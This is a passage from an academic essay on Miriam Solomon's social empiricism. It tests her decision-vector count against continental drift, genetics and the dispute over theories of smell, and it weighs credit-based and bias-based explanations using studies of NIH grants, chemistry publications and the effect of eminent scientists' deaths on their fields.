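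Wesloh suspects that Oreskes misread Solomon, and points to two passages from 1994 in which Solomon's wording is milder. There, Solomon considers a consensus appropriate if "the theory selected has greater empirical success" and if that success produced the agreement. Plate tectonics easily meets both conditions. But in the 2001 book Solomon says that consensus is appropriate only in the extreme case in which one theory has all the successes, so Oreskes read the book correctly.

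Going back to the milder version would also weaken Solomon's criticism of the genetics consensus. By the 1950s classical and molecular genetics probably had more successes than the study of the cytoplasm, so the consensus might also pass a test of greater success. She could still object that it formed because of ideology rather than success. But she could no longer object simply that the losing side had successes of its own, which is her main complaint in the cases of McClintock, Sager and Sonneborn.

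Solomon has a better defence. Her standard requires one theory to have all the available successes in its domain, and a phenomenon that no theory explains is not an available success. An anomaly therefore counts against the consensus on plate tectonics only if some rival could explain it. Wesloh's summary lists the anomalies as gaps in plate tectonics, without crediting any other theory with explaining them. The Earth's strength is the doubtful case, because Jeffreys had based his argument against drift on it, and a defender of fixed continents could claim to explain it better. If that claim were right, Solomon's rule would have had a few geologists keep developing the older view in 1970. This is less absurd than it sounds, because her rule gives such a theory attention only in proportion to its successes.

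The size of the domain also matters. Science News' *How the Earth-shaking theory of plate tectonics was born* quotes Oreskes describing plate tectonics as the first global theory that earth scientists generally accepted. The wider the domain, the more likely it is that some small rival theory explains something in it. Solomon needs a principled way to set the domain, because otherwise she could justify almost any consensus by drawing it narrowly or reject it by drawing it widely.

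Oreskes also complains that Solomon exaggerates the novelty of her position. Solomon offers a middle way between the view that evidence settles scientific disputes and the view that social forces do, but Oreskes says historians have been taking that path for decades. According to Wesloh, Oreskes's examples include Kuhn, Bruno Latour's *Laboratory Life*, Martin Rudwick's study of a long dispute among Victorian geologists, and Peter Galison's *Image and Logic*, on the experimental traditions of modern physics.

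In her 2008 response to critics, Solomon says that she is proposing a standard as well as describing what scientists do. This is a fair reply, since a historian can show that rivalry and evidence both shaped a dispute without taking any view on how geologists should have divided their effort. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because Solomon's standard needs the history to be right. If Rudwick or Galison found that scientists trade and negotiate across their differences, for example, then a list of separate vectors that push people towards one theory or another may be a poor description of how opinion forms. Wylie records that Oreskes and Longino both discussed whether studying how science actually works can support norms at all.

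The remaining objection concerns the use of dissent as a political weapon. Solomon describes dissenters as marginal voices whom funders should support, and Oreskes replies that some dissenters are not underprivileged at all. Solomon answers that she does not favour all dissent, and that it is productive when it develops empirical successes that other theories lack.

Wesloh asks how anyone can recognise productive dissent except in hindsight. The historical cases suggest that this is possible more often than one might expect. Wegener could already explain the southern fossils in the 1920s, and Sager had results on cytoplasmic inheritance to show her colleagues. A contemporary who asked what each dissenter could explain would have found something specific. The tobacco companies mostly paid for studies that raised doubts about other people's findings, and such studies add no successes to a rival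 theory. The test is weaker against an industry that funds real research into minor causes of lung cancer, because that work would have successes, and its sponsors would publicise them for reasons unrelated to understanding cancer.

### Could credit explain the same facts?

Solomon's own account of French genetics includes a credit motive, the wish to be heard above the Americans. This motive helped draw French biologists away from a crowded field in which others had a head start and toward the cytoplasm and the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Kitcher's chemists leave a crowded method for the same reason, although the credit the French sought was partly national.

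Credit alone could lead laboratories to divide their research along national lines. Suppose an American laboratory can expect 10 units of credit a year from classical genetics, while a French one, far from the leading groups and later to hear of their results, can expect only 5. Either would get 8 units from research on the cytoplasm. The French laboratory then earns more credit by working on the cytoplasm and the American one by staying with classical genetics, even if their members agree completely about which line of work is more promising. An observer who saw only this difference in their research might attribute it to tradition or ideology.

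This works only if someone gives the French their 8 units of credit. Most American geneticists thought little of such research, so much of the reward presumably came from French universities and colleagues. This may be why a young American geneticist who wanted recognition had reason to avoid McClintock's problems, while one in France with the same motive could build a career on related problems, since different people decided who got posts there. If that is right, credit spread researchers across different problems because institutions were separate, and that separation owed much to the conservatism that Solomon lists as another vector.

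Ephrussi's career casts doubt on a simpler explanation based on training. He began as an embryologist, as Solomon's account would predict, but in the 1930s he worked in Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory in California, the centre of classical genetics. He knew the American approach first-hand, so unfamiliarity can't explain why he turned to the cytoplasm.

The credit account explains the early history of drift less well. A northern geologist who cared only about recognition might have worked on drift even while thinking it unlikely, since few competitors worked on it and the reward for being right would have been enormous. But the supporters Solomon describes tended to be people who had seen southern rocks or had a theoretical use for moving continents, which suggests that they believed in drift. She mentions nobody who worked on it while thinking it unlikely. A defender of the credit account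 could reply that the risk was not worth taking, because editors and colleagues would not have recognised the results.

Lawrence Morley's case gives this reply some support. In 1963 Morley, a geophysicist at the Geological Survey of Canada, wrote a paper explaining the magnetic stripes by seafloor spreading. *Nature* rejected it, and in the same year published the same idea by Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge. Copeland (2025) suggests that the journal's editors may have thought less of the Canadian survey than of Cambridge. Morley had a distinguished career, but he seldom gets credit for the idea because his paper was not published and so could not be cited. If someone who was right could miss out on credit as late as 1963, a geologist in the 1930s had even less reason to expect a reward for supporting drift.

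The two accounts make different predictions about timing in the 1960s. Once the evidence for drift was strong, a desire for credit should have made a geologist move quickly, because the rewards would go to those who accepted it first, while pride in earlier results should have slowed her down. Members of the Lamont group resisted at first, against their interest in being early, but some then changed sides and benefited greatly. In 1968, Le Pichon published a worldwide model of plate motions, and Heirtzler and his colleagues used the magnetic stripes to date large areas of the ocean floor. Pride or loyalty to Ewing better explains the delay, but the desire for credit explains the speed of what followed at least as well as Solomon's bandwagon effect does. A letter or diary in which one of the Lamont geologists weighed the chance of being first would be better evidence than any further argument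 about the pattern.

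## A worked count of decision vectors: theories of smell

Geologists had settled the argument over drift long before Solomon wrote about it, but in *Norms of Epistemic Diversity* she applied her method to an ongoing dispute about how the nose recognises smells. She listed the non-empirical decision vectors for and against a minority theory, counted them, and suggested how to make the numbers equal. The case tests whether anyone can use her standard before a dispute is over.

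### Shape and vibration

People have about 400 kinds of smell receptor, which are proteins on nerve cells high in the nose. Most specialists accept the theory that a molecule activates a receptor by fitting into a pocket in it. This is usually called the shape theory, although the fit also depends on electric charge and on how the molecule bonds with the walls of the pocket. One molecule may activate several kinds of receptor, and the brain recognises a smell from the combination.

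The shape theory predicted smells poorly. Chemists who knew a molecule's exact structure often could not say what it would smell like. Some molecules with nearly the same shape smelled quite different, and some with very different shapes smelled alike.

In 1938 G. M. Dyson proposed that smell receptors detect the vibrations of molecules, an idea R. H. Wright later developed and the biophysicist Luca Turin revived in 1996. The atoms in a molecule vibrate like weights joined by springs, and each kind of bond has its own frequencies. In Turin's proposal, an electron in the receptor can jump from one place to another only if it loses a certain amount of energy. If a molecule in the receptor's pocket vibrates at the matching frequency, it absorbs that energy, the electron jumps, and the receptor switches on.

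Turin's vibration theory could explain some facts that were awkward for the shape theory. Certain boron compounds smell of sulphur though they contain none, and bonds between boron and hydrogen vibrate at nearly the same frequency as bonds between sulphur and hydrogen. But the two mirror-image forms of the molecule carvone smell different, one of spearmint and the other of caraway, even though their vibrations are identical. The shape theory explains this easily, since a receptor that fits one form need not fit the other. Turin had to add that one form sits in the receptor at an angle that hides some of its vibrations. Each theory had something in its favour that the other lacked, so by Solomon's standard some researchers should have been working on each.

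### The score

Solomon found three non-empirical vectors against Turin: academic conservatism, the interests of the fragrance industry, and his own conduct. She found none in his favour, so the count was 3 to 0. It became 3 to 1 when the journalist Chandler Burr published *The Emperor of Scent*, a sympathetic book about Turin, and 3 to 2 when Turin's company, Flexitral, began designing scents using his vibration theory, which created a commercial interest in the theory.

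Solomon then suggests ways to even the count at 3 to 3. Any of the remedies from her 2001 work, such as a targeted grant or a prize, would add one vector for Turin. Removing one of the three against him would also even the count, but a funder can't abolish academic conservatism, whereas it can set up a grant in a few months.

Solomon also considers gender ideology, which she treats as equal on both sides. According to a well-known feminist critique of cell biology in her references, biologists had described the sperm as active and the egg as passive because of assumptions about men and women. One can imagine a similar reading of a molecule that enters a waiting receptor. Counting the influence once on each side changes the tally from 3–2 to 4–3, so Turin is still one behind. Her method therefore doesn't require her to decide whether the ideology is true or whether scientists ought to hold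 it.

The philosopher Sharyn Clough would not let gender ideology cancel out in this way. In *Values as Evidence* (2018), she argues that sexist and racist values are beliefs with poor empirical support, which scientists should keep out of their hypotheses, and that many feminist values are well supported and belong in hypotheses where they are relevant. So if a sexist assumption helped both theories of smell equally, she would count it as a fault in both. Her *Using Values as Evidence When There's Evidence For Values* (2020) answers Solomon's doubts about whether values are beliefs. The disagreement does not change the score for smell, since Solomon puts the ideology on both sides. But if Clough is right, an influence that Solomon would count as a non-empirical vector may be a belief that the evidence supports or undermines, and anyone counting vectors has to find out which first.

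### What happened to the vibration theory

The two theories make different predictions about deuterium, a form of hydrogen that is about twice as heavy. If a chemist replaces a molecule's hydrogen with deuterium, its shape hardly changes but its vibrations slow down. For two atoms joined by a bond of stiffness k, the frequency is proportional to

√(k/μ), where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

and m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the atoms. For carbon (mass 12) and hydrogen (mass 1), μ is about 0.92, and for carbon and deuterium it is about 1.71. The frequency therefore falls by about 27 per cent. If receptors detect vibrations, the heavy molecule should smell different.

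Andreas Keller and Leslie Vosshall (2004) tested Turin's theory in *A Psychophysical Test of the Vibration Theory of Olfaction*. Their volunteers could not tell ordinary acetophenone from a version with deuterium. Two of Turin's other claims also failed, including that a mixture of two chemicals whose combined vibrations resemble those of vanillin would smell of vanilla. Solomon cites this paper but still wanted more support for Turin. This is consistent with her view, because a theory can fail several tests and keep some successes.

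Turin and his colleagues later produced some evidence for the vibration theory. In 2011 they reported that fruit flies could distinguish molecules with deuterium from those without. Simon Gane, Turin and others (2013) repeated the acetophenone test in *Molecular Vibration-Sensing Component in Human Olfaction* and, like Keller and Vosshall, found that people could not smell the difference. But their subjects could easily distinguish two versions of a musk. The musk has 28 hydrogen atoms to replace and acetophenone has only eight, so the effect on the musk's vibrations might be easier to notice.

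Smell tests are hard to interpret because people perceive smells differently. Barwich and Smith (2022), in *From Molecules to Perception*, describe a chemical that may seem strong and musky to one person and light, sweet and pear-like to another, and they attribute such differences largely to genetic variation in the smell system. Two panels could therefore disagree without either having made a mistake. Such variation does not explain the conflict over deuterium, though, because both groups got the same result with acetophenone, and the result that needed explaining was the one with musk.

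In *Implausibility of the vibrational theory of olfaction*, Eric Block and colleagues (2015) tested receptors in cultured cells. A human receptor that responds to musk responded equally to musks with and without deuterium. The other receptors they tested also responded equally to odorants with and without deuterium. They also argued that other vibrations in the receptor would easily suppress the electron jump Turin had proposed. Supporters of the vibration theory could object that receptors in cultured kidney cells may behave differently from those in a nose, and that the group had tested only a few of the 400 or so receptors. But Gane's result had given supporters the most reason to expect a difference in the musk receptor.

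From 2023, biologists could see how odour molecules sit inside receptors. Christian Billesbølle and colleagues (2023), in *Structural basis of odorant recognition by a human odorant receptor*, determined the structure of a receptor holding propionate, a small fatty acid with a cheesy smell. A pocket tightly enclosed the molecule, and altering the pocket's walls changed which lengths of fatty acid the receptor preferred. In 2024 Claire de March and colleagues added structures of engineered receptors, some of which held their molecules in quite different ways. These structures do not prove that no electron jumps across the molecule. But if the pocket's size and the contacts with its walls explain which molecules a receptor accepts, there is little left to explain by vibration.

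### Was the advice good?

The vibration theory now looks wrong, but that doesn't show Solomon was wrong to recommend more support for it in 2006. A community can have good reason to keep a few people working on a theory that later fails, and this one was cheap to test. If a funder had paid for a careful test with musk soon after the acetophenone result, biologists might have had an answer several years before 2013.

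A stronger criticism is that she tried to make more people favour Turin's theory when the field needed experiments on it, which sceptics could also do. Keller and Vosshall tested the theory without being supporters, as did Block and his colleagues. Biologists determined the receptor structures with general methods for imaging proteins, much as the magnetic stripes on the sea floor were found during a survey of ocean depths. A funder could have noticed, without counting any vectors, that nobody had properly tested an important prediction.

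Solomon counts Burr's book as a vector for Turin's theory, but its most visible effect on research was to prompt an experiment that counted against it. An editorial accompanying Keller and Vosshall's paper in *Nature Neuroscience* said that the theory had almost no standing among scientists and that the journal was publishing a test of it only because of the publicity it had received. The credit account explains this quite well. Refuting a theory that hardly any specialist believes normally earns little recognition, but a bestselling book made the refutation interesting enough for a leading journal. The book raised the reward for work on vibration whichever way the results came out.

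Adding equal numbers of non-empirical vectors to both sides also helps a weaker theory more as it falls further behind. If ten empirical vectors now favoured shape and one favoured vibration, three non-empirical vectors on each side would raise vibration's share of the total from 9 to 24 per cent, a generous share for a theory so far behind. Solomon would have to answer that a theory with no successes of its own deserves no attention, and the musk result may not be such a success. The difference in smell could come from an impurity in one of the samples, or from enzymes in the nose that break down heavy and ordinary molecules at different speeds. If either explanation is right, supporters of the shape theory can also account for the result.

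### Counting without weighing

Solomon calls her tally an improper linear model, a term from research on prediction. A linear model adds up weighted factors, as Pirozelli's version of Kuhn does. A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit past data, while an improper one uses weights chosen some other way, such as by guessing or by making them all equal. Solomon's weights are equal, so academic conservatism and a popular book each count as one.

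The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended such models in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one of his examples, judges tried to predict graduate students' grades from facts about the students. On average, their predictions correlated 0.33 with the grades, where 1 would be a perfect match. Weights fitted to some students and applied to others achieved 0.57, and equal weights achieved 0.60. Equal weights can do better because fitted weights partly reflect accidents in the data used to fit them. The philosophers Bishop and Trout note that some of these formulas are easy to use, but that finding them takes some expertise.

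Dawes's result depends on conditions that his examples met. Someone has to choose factors that are related to the outcome and know in which direction each one works. It also helps if the factors tend to go together, as test scores and past grades do. Suppose that two factors, measured on the same scale, deserve weights of 3 and 1. If the factors correlate at 0.5, the simple total and the correctly weighted total correlate at 0.96, so the wrong weights hardly matter. If the factors correlate at −0.5, the two totals correlate at only 0.76.

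The direction of Solomon's vectors is less certain than that of test scores. Turin's company gave him a commercial reason to promote his theory, but it may also have made other scientists trust him less. Burr's book attracted readers, but it also prompted an experimental test. There is also no reason to think that academic conservatism, the industry's interests and a journalist's enthusiasm are generally positively correlated.

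Dawes could also check his models against grades. To do the same, Solomon would need a large number of past disputes, with the vectors counted in each and some measure of how well the science did. She has a handful of cases that she chose herself. Without such a check, it's hard to know whether equal weights work better than an informed guess, or whether a field with a level score does better than one with a score of 3 to 1.

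Even if Solomon's vectors met all these conditions, she would be using the model for a different purpose. Dawes wanted to rank students, and a model with poor weights can still rank most of them correctly. Solomon wants to know when two sides are level, which depends directly on the weights. If the industry's interests were five times as strong as any other vector, a score of 3 to 3 would become 7 to 3.

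Her method still works for some comparisons. If Burr's book helped Turin at all, and nothing else changed, then 3 to 1 was closer to balance than 3 to 0, however strong each vector was. A funder can therefore know that one more grant is a step in the right direction without knowing any weights, but can't tell from the count when to stop.

### What counts as one vector?

The score also depends on finding the vectors, and Rolin and Wray report that the philosophers Robert Klee and Warren Schmaus both found it unclear how anyone could do so. Smell is a fairly easy case because the book and the company were public knowledge, so nobody needed to search private letters as historians do. But it is hard to be sure that the list is complete. For example, Solomon's tally has no separate entry for the Nobel Prize that Linda Buck and Richard Axel won in 2004 for discovering the family of smell receptors.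 The prize did not settle how receptors recognise molecules, but it may well have added prestige to the approach most biologists already took.

It is also hard to decide which vectors are non-empirical, a problem Clough and Richardson raised in the commentaries that Wylie introduced. Burr's book could count as either kind, because it described Turin's experiments to a wide audience and Solomon counts vivid data as an empirical vector. The company is also hard to classify. Its money is a non-empirical reason to back Turin, but using his theory to design successful new scents would have been an empirical success.

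Academic conservatism may be partly a demand for consistency with what biologists already know about how proteins recognise molecules. Rolin and Wray point out that consistency is a non-empirical vector by Solomon's definition, yet a scientist can openly defend it, because inconsistent statements can't all be true. Their argument concerns consistency within a theory. Consistency with accepted biology is a weaker ground for judging a theory, since the accepted biology may be wrong. Still, a reviewer who asks for unusually good evidence that an electron jumps across a receptor is doing something quite different from one who dislikes newcomers, though Solomon's label covers both.

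Schmaus also objects that Solomon uses "social" to mean only a distribution of properties that an outsider can observe, and leaves out the role of social norms in scientists' thinking. The encyclopedia of ISKO, a society for the study of how people organise knowledge, quotes this objection. The reviewer's demand for better evidence is an example of a norm, because reviewers generally expect one another to make it. If 50 reviewers follow the same norm, it isn't obvious whether to count one influence or 50.

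The table shows how the score changes under other ways of dividing and sorting the same influences. None of these ways is obviously less reasonable than Solomon's.

| How to count | Against Turin | For Turin | What would make the numbers equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon's list | 3 | 2 | One more vector for Turin |
| Count four fragrance companies separately | 6 | 2 | Four more for Turin |
| Count Burr's book as an empirical vector | 3 | 1 | Two more for Turin |
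| Count conservatism and the reaction to Turin's conduct as one dislike of outsiders | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Do the same, and count press coverage separately from the book | 2 | 3 | One more against Turin |

Solomon could reply that diversity is a blunt tool and that she never claimed precision. This is a good reply to the second and third rows, where the funder would still help Turin but by a different amount. It doesn't work for the last two, where the funder would do nothing or would help the other side. Her original score of 3 to 0 depends much less on how the vectors are counted. Counting conservatism and the reaction against Turin's conduct as one vector makes it 2 to 0, and counting four companies makes it 6 to 0, but Turin is behind in each case. So the count is most reliable when one theory has no vectors in its favor, and a funder could probably see that without counting.

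## Surveys and career records of working scientists

Solomon gave each influence on the theories of smell the same weight because she had no measure of its strength. Large studies of working scientists can provide rough measures, although most were designed to answer other questions. They also bear on four points where explanations based on credit and on bias predict different behaviour: whether people work on lines of research they think less likely to succeed, whether they leave crowded lines, whether they follow a change in reward, and whether people who face the same rewards choose differently.

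### Temperament and opinion

Sulik, Rim and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*, asked psychologists where they stood on 16 disputed questions, such as whether human thought would be unrecognisable without language and whether the key to behaviour lies in its biological mechanisms. They emailed 278,692 addresses of people who had published in psychology journals, and 7,973 people completed the survey. Respondents answered each question by moving a slider between two opposed positions. They also listed their research areas, topics and methods, and answered questionnaires about their own ways of thinking.

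Psychologists' temperament correlated with their opinions on most of the questions. Tolerance of ambiguity, roughly how comfortable a person is with unclear or loosely structured things, was the trait linked to the widest range of opinions. Psychologists who were more tolerant of ambiguity were less inclined to see people as rational and self-interested (a correlation of −0.18), less sure that things like working memory really exist (−0.15), and more in favor of explanations that combine several mental processes (0.12). Those who preferred to think in words were slightly more likely to believe that language is central to human thought.

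These associations are small. Those that passed a strict test of statistical significance ranged from 0.04 to 0.18 in size, and a correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers. If a field were split evenly on some question, a correlation of 0.18 would mean that about 57 per cent of people one standard deviation above average on the trait took one side, compared with 43 per cent of those one standard deviation below.

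Sulik and colleagues compared all possible pairs of respondents, about 32 million, on how similar they were in their opinions, traits, and research areas, methods and topics. Pairs with similar traits tended to have similar opinions, even after controlling for research area, methods and topics. The effect of traits (0.022) was about half that of methods (0.046) and close to that of research area (0.026).

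Some of the psychologists' opinions were much more strongly associated with their methods than with their temperament. Those who used brain imaging rated the importance of people's social environment about 12 points lower on the 100-point scale than those who did not, while an extra standard deviation of tolerance for ambiguity went with a rating about 2 points higher. Solomon would expect this if scientists are most impressed by data they gather themselves. But students who already doubted that social surroundings matter may have chosen brain-imaging laboratories for that reason, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether the opinion or the method came first.

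The survey's evidence on whether scientists pursue the approaches they believe in favours bias over credit. Respondents who built mathematical models thought such models more important to progress in psychology than other respondents did, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. If many of them had taken up modelling only because few others were doing it, the gap should have been smaller. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody asked respondents how likely their own line of work was to succeed compared with its rivals. Someone who chose a method to advance their career might also come to believe in it afterwards.

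Credit can also explain part of the effect of temperament. Psychologists' odds of using mathematical models were about a third higher for each standard deviation increase in spatial imagery. Those with stronger imagery may be better at mathematics and so may expect more recognition from modelling. Credit does not as easily explain why tolerance of ambiguity should affect whether someone thinks working memory is real, since holding that opinion requires no particular skill.

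Only 3 per cent of the people invited took part, and they had published more, and more recently, than those who did not. The traits were self-reported, and years of research may have changed them. Sulik and colleagues also looked for the associations in people's publications, where similar traits had very little effect on citing similar work (about 0.003, against 0.30 for a shared research area). Psychologists' traits therefore seem to have more to do with their views on the big questions than with their day-to-day work.

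Ideology is prominent in Solomon's histories, but an earlier study that Sulik and colleagues describe found almost no link between psychologists' politics and their disagreements about research methods. This doesn't rule out an effect of ideology on genetics in the 1930s, but it is a reason not to assume one in every dispute.

*Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018), a preliminary study, surveyed climate scientists, experts on climate policy, astrophysicists, and a university's students and alumni about why experts disagree. Every group gave considerable weight to causes connected with evidence and reasoning. The groups agreed less about other causes, such as political ideology or the wish to defend a theory that represents one's life's work. Students and alumni rated these causes as important, the climate experts rated them near the middle of the scale, and the astrophysicists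 rated them below the middle. Such motives may matter less in astrophysics, but scientists may also be slow to notice them in colleagues or unwilling to mention them, so their ratings are a poor guide to how strong the motives are.

### The price of a new topic

If scientists choose topics for the rewards, a funder should be able to get them to switch topics by changing the rewards. The economist Kyle Myers tested this with data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Most NIH money goes to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also calls for research on narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Each call offers about $2–3 million. Myers's data cover 453 calls from 2006 to 2009.

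He measured how closely each scientist's earlier publications resembled the topic of each call, then looked at who applied. The calls varied in how much money they offered and how close they were to a given scientist's work. By comparing how money and similarity affected applications, he could work out how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) concludes that even a small change in a scientist's research direction takes a substantial amount of money. The abstract of the earlier working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", at an extra $1 million a year, a fourfold increase in funds. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) used a different scale and estimated that a scientist would expect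 about $4 million to change her research by 30 per cent, far more than any of the NIH's common grants provides.

Familiarity with the topic affected who applied much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So nearly all the response came from people already doing work very close to what the funder wanted.

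Scientists did respond to money, as the credit account predicts, but weakly. This could reflect bias, since people attached to a topic by training would behave this way, but the difficulty of retraining can also keep credit-seekers in place. Myers himself attributes the weak response to the difficulty of adjusting in a highly specialised science.

Applicants' publications after the grants help a little in separating the two. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. If retraining were the only obstacle, scientists who had already retrained would have had less reason to return to their old topics. Their return suggests either that they preferred those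 topics, which fits bias, or that the new ones brought too little recognition once the grant ran out, which fits credit. The data do not show which explanation is right.

Applicants also had to consider competition, since a call that attracts many rivals is worth less to each of them, and Myers's model allows for this. In *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, a summary of the working paper, Dinerstein concludes that applicants choose the path they think most likely to win funding. Kitcher's chemists face a similar choice. But competing for a grant differs from competing for a discovery, and a scientist may avoid a crowded call while still working in a crowded field.

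Myers's results raise a problem for Solomon's advice that funders offer targeted grants for neglected theories. The scientists who respond to such grants are those already working on something close to the topic, and a neglected theory has few of them. A grant may keep the theory's existing supporters working on it without attracting many new ones, and any it does attract may not stay. But Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

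None of this shows how students choose their first topic, because Myers studied people with research records, for whom a change is expensive. Evidence of a penalty for changing direction also comes from outside the NIH. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), which concerns persistence in a field transformed by deep learning, cites *The pivot penalty in research* by Hill and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025). As the latter's title suggests, when researchers move away from their earlier work, what they do next tends to have less impact. A scientist who wants credit therefore has a reason to stay with a familiar topic, even if many others are working on it.

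### Whether risk pays

Kitcher's model assumes that a scientist can gain by working on problems that few others are working on. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) tested something close to this in biomedical chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*. The *American Sociological Review* published the study in 2015, but the figures here come from the 2013 version. Foster and colleagues used about 6.5 million abstracts, each labelled with the chemicals it concerned. They counted a link between two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same article, and mapped these links year by year.

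They then sorted the links in each year's articles from 1983 to 2008. Of these links, 85.8 per cent repeated one already on the map, 12.4 per cent joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 per cent involved a chemical that was new to the map.

These shares hardly changed in 25 years, although the map grew much larger and the number of untried links for every known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Foster and colleagues take this as a sign that scientists were not responding to new opportunities. They also fitted a model of an average scientist choosing among the available links, and found that the preference for repeating known ones rose sharply over the period.

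This is weak evidence about crowding, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals, and most pairs may be worthless. Nobody knows how many promising links scientists left unstudied. *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) describes more directly what scientists chose to study. It used millions of articles over 30 years and found that biomedical scientists mostly explored the neighbourhood of central, important molecules. Some concentration fits Kitcher's model, in which most credit-seekers would choose the method most likely to succeed. It also fits Solomon's account, because the best-known molecules are the most vivid.

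Whether leaving the crowd pays depends on the chance of failure as well as the reward for success. Foster and colleagues write the expected number of citations for a type of project as

E(S) = p(S) × mean citations of published articles of that type,

where p(S) is the chance that the project leads to a publication. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, articles with a new link received 11.00, and articles with a new chemical received 12.90. For a scientist who cares only about expected citations, a project on a new link is worth choosing if its chance of publication is more than 8.38/11.00, or 76 per cent, of the chance for a conventional project. For a new chemical the figure is 65 per cent. If conventional projects produced a paper nine times out of ten, the riskier ones would have to succeed about 69 and 58 per cent of the time.

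Foster and colleagues think risky projects are unlikely to succeed often enough for citations to make up for the risk. This is a judgement, since failed projects leave no article to count. They may well be right, but a laboratory that looks for a new link and doesn't find one can often publish something about the known ones, so trying something new may be less risky than their calculation implies.

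If their judgement is right, the desire for citations draws scientists into the same areas, whereas Kitcher's prize spreads them out. This may be because citations, unlike a prize, come from other researchers, mostly those working on related problems. A scientist who moves to an empty area has no competitors there, but she also has few colleagues to cite her.

Yet some scientists do take risks. Foster and colleagues looked at the winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry and found that their articles contained more new chemicals and new links than other scientists' articles. The most cited articles did too. They conclude that scientists sometimes take risks in the hope of extraordinary recognition. On this explanation, credit does produce diversity, but through the hope of a rare, large reward, because ordinary citations do not make up for the risk.

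Prizewinners' careers can't show that the hope of recognition leads scientists to take risks, because the risk-takers among them are the ones who succeeded. Suppose that some chemists try new compounds out of curiosity, or because their supervisors did, and never think about prizes. A few of them will make great discoveries, so prizewinners will still have taken more risks than average. A prize may also make its winner secure enough to take risks later. To show that the hope of recognition caused the risk-taking, one would need to know what scientists expected when they chose their projects.

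Foster and colleagues looked at what chemists studied, not how they studied it. Koppman and Leahey (2019), in *Who moves to the methodological edge*, point out that few studies examine why scientists do unconventional research, and that most of those concern unusual topics or theories, not unusual methods. Kitcher's chemists had to choose between methods, so the findings from biomedical chemistry are only indirect evidence about them.

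James Evans, a co-author of both studies of chemistry, blames institutions for scientists' caution. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), he suggests rewarding groups, as Bell Labs once did, or funding people independently of their projects so that they can spread risk over several. Either would change scientists' rewards without requiring them to change their opinions. But if scientists stay near familiar molecules because they find them more interesting, the effect would be smaller than he hopes.

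### After a leading scientist dies

Peer pressure and deference to authority are hard to study because a respected scientist's opinions usually come with good evidence. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin 2019) uses the deaths of eminent scientists as a natural experiment. When an eminent scientist dies, the evidence in her field stays the same, but her authority over it weakens. If other scientists then change what they work on, something besides the evidence was influencing them.

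The study covers 452 leading life scientists, mostly in American medical schools, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their average age was 61. Azoulay and colleagues used an algorithm that groups articles by subject to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently published, and compared those subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist had not died.

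After a star scientist died, the number of articles by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. That increase grew over the following years. The number of newcomers' articles that ended up among the most cited 1 per cent in biomedicine rose by about 38 per cent, but the number in the least cited quarter did not rise.

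The increase came largely from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though most were not beginners. They worked on its central topics but drew on different literature, and only articles that cited no earlier work from the subfield became more common. A measure of how far new work displaces earlier work showed no radical break.

Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that the stars had been keeping outsiders away. Only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications in their last five years, and only three had edited journals. The star's eminence mattered more. Outsiders' output rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a star with above-average citations, but by only about 4 per cent after the death of one of the others, which could be chance. The prospect of challenging a famous scientist seems to have been enough to deter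 outsiders.

Credit explains well why outsiders might take up competing work after a celebrated scientist dies. While she is alive, an outsider may expect little recognition for such work, since her allies will review it and readers will credit the better-known scientist. Her death raises the outsider's expected reward. Deference to authority, one of the biases Solomon describes, also explains it if outsiders had believed that she was right or was already handling the subject well.

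The timing slightly favours the credit explanation. People who feared a star scientist's opposition have reason to stop when she dies, while those who trusted her judgement have no obvious reason to, because her papers are still available and no less convincing. But she also becomes less vivid to colleagues once she no longer lectures or attends conferences, and Solomon holds that vividness affects people's choices. Surveying outsiders before and after such a death, about both their opinion of the star's theories and how they expected colleagues to receive a rival theory, could distinguish the two explanations.

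Crowding explains less of the increase. Credit-seekers would take the places of the collaborators who left, but the outsiders seem to have done more than that, even allowing for the star's own articles, which the totals leave out. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the articles in these subfields, so their decline removed about 2 per cent of the total, while the outsiders added nearly 8 per cent. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, although that estimate is imprecise.

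The collaborators published less on the subject, which they would have had no reason to do if only their training had tied them to it. Their output depended on the star herself, perhaps through her ideas, her laboratory or her grants. A funder who wanted to protect a minority line of work might therefore need to consider how much of it depends on one person.

Even after a star died, outsiders entered a subfield less readily if its researchers shared a narrow set of techniques or often collaborated with one another, or if the star's former colleagues could influence funding and publication. Azoulay and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because such subfields may differ in other ways. They also warn against applying their results to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

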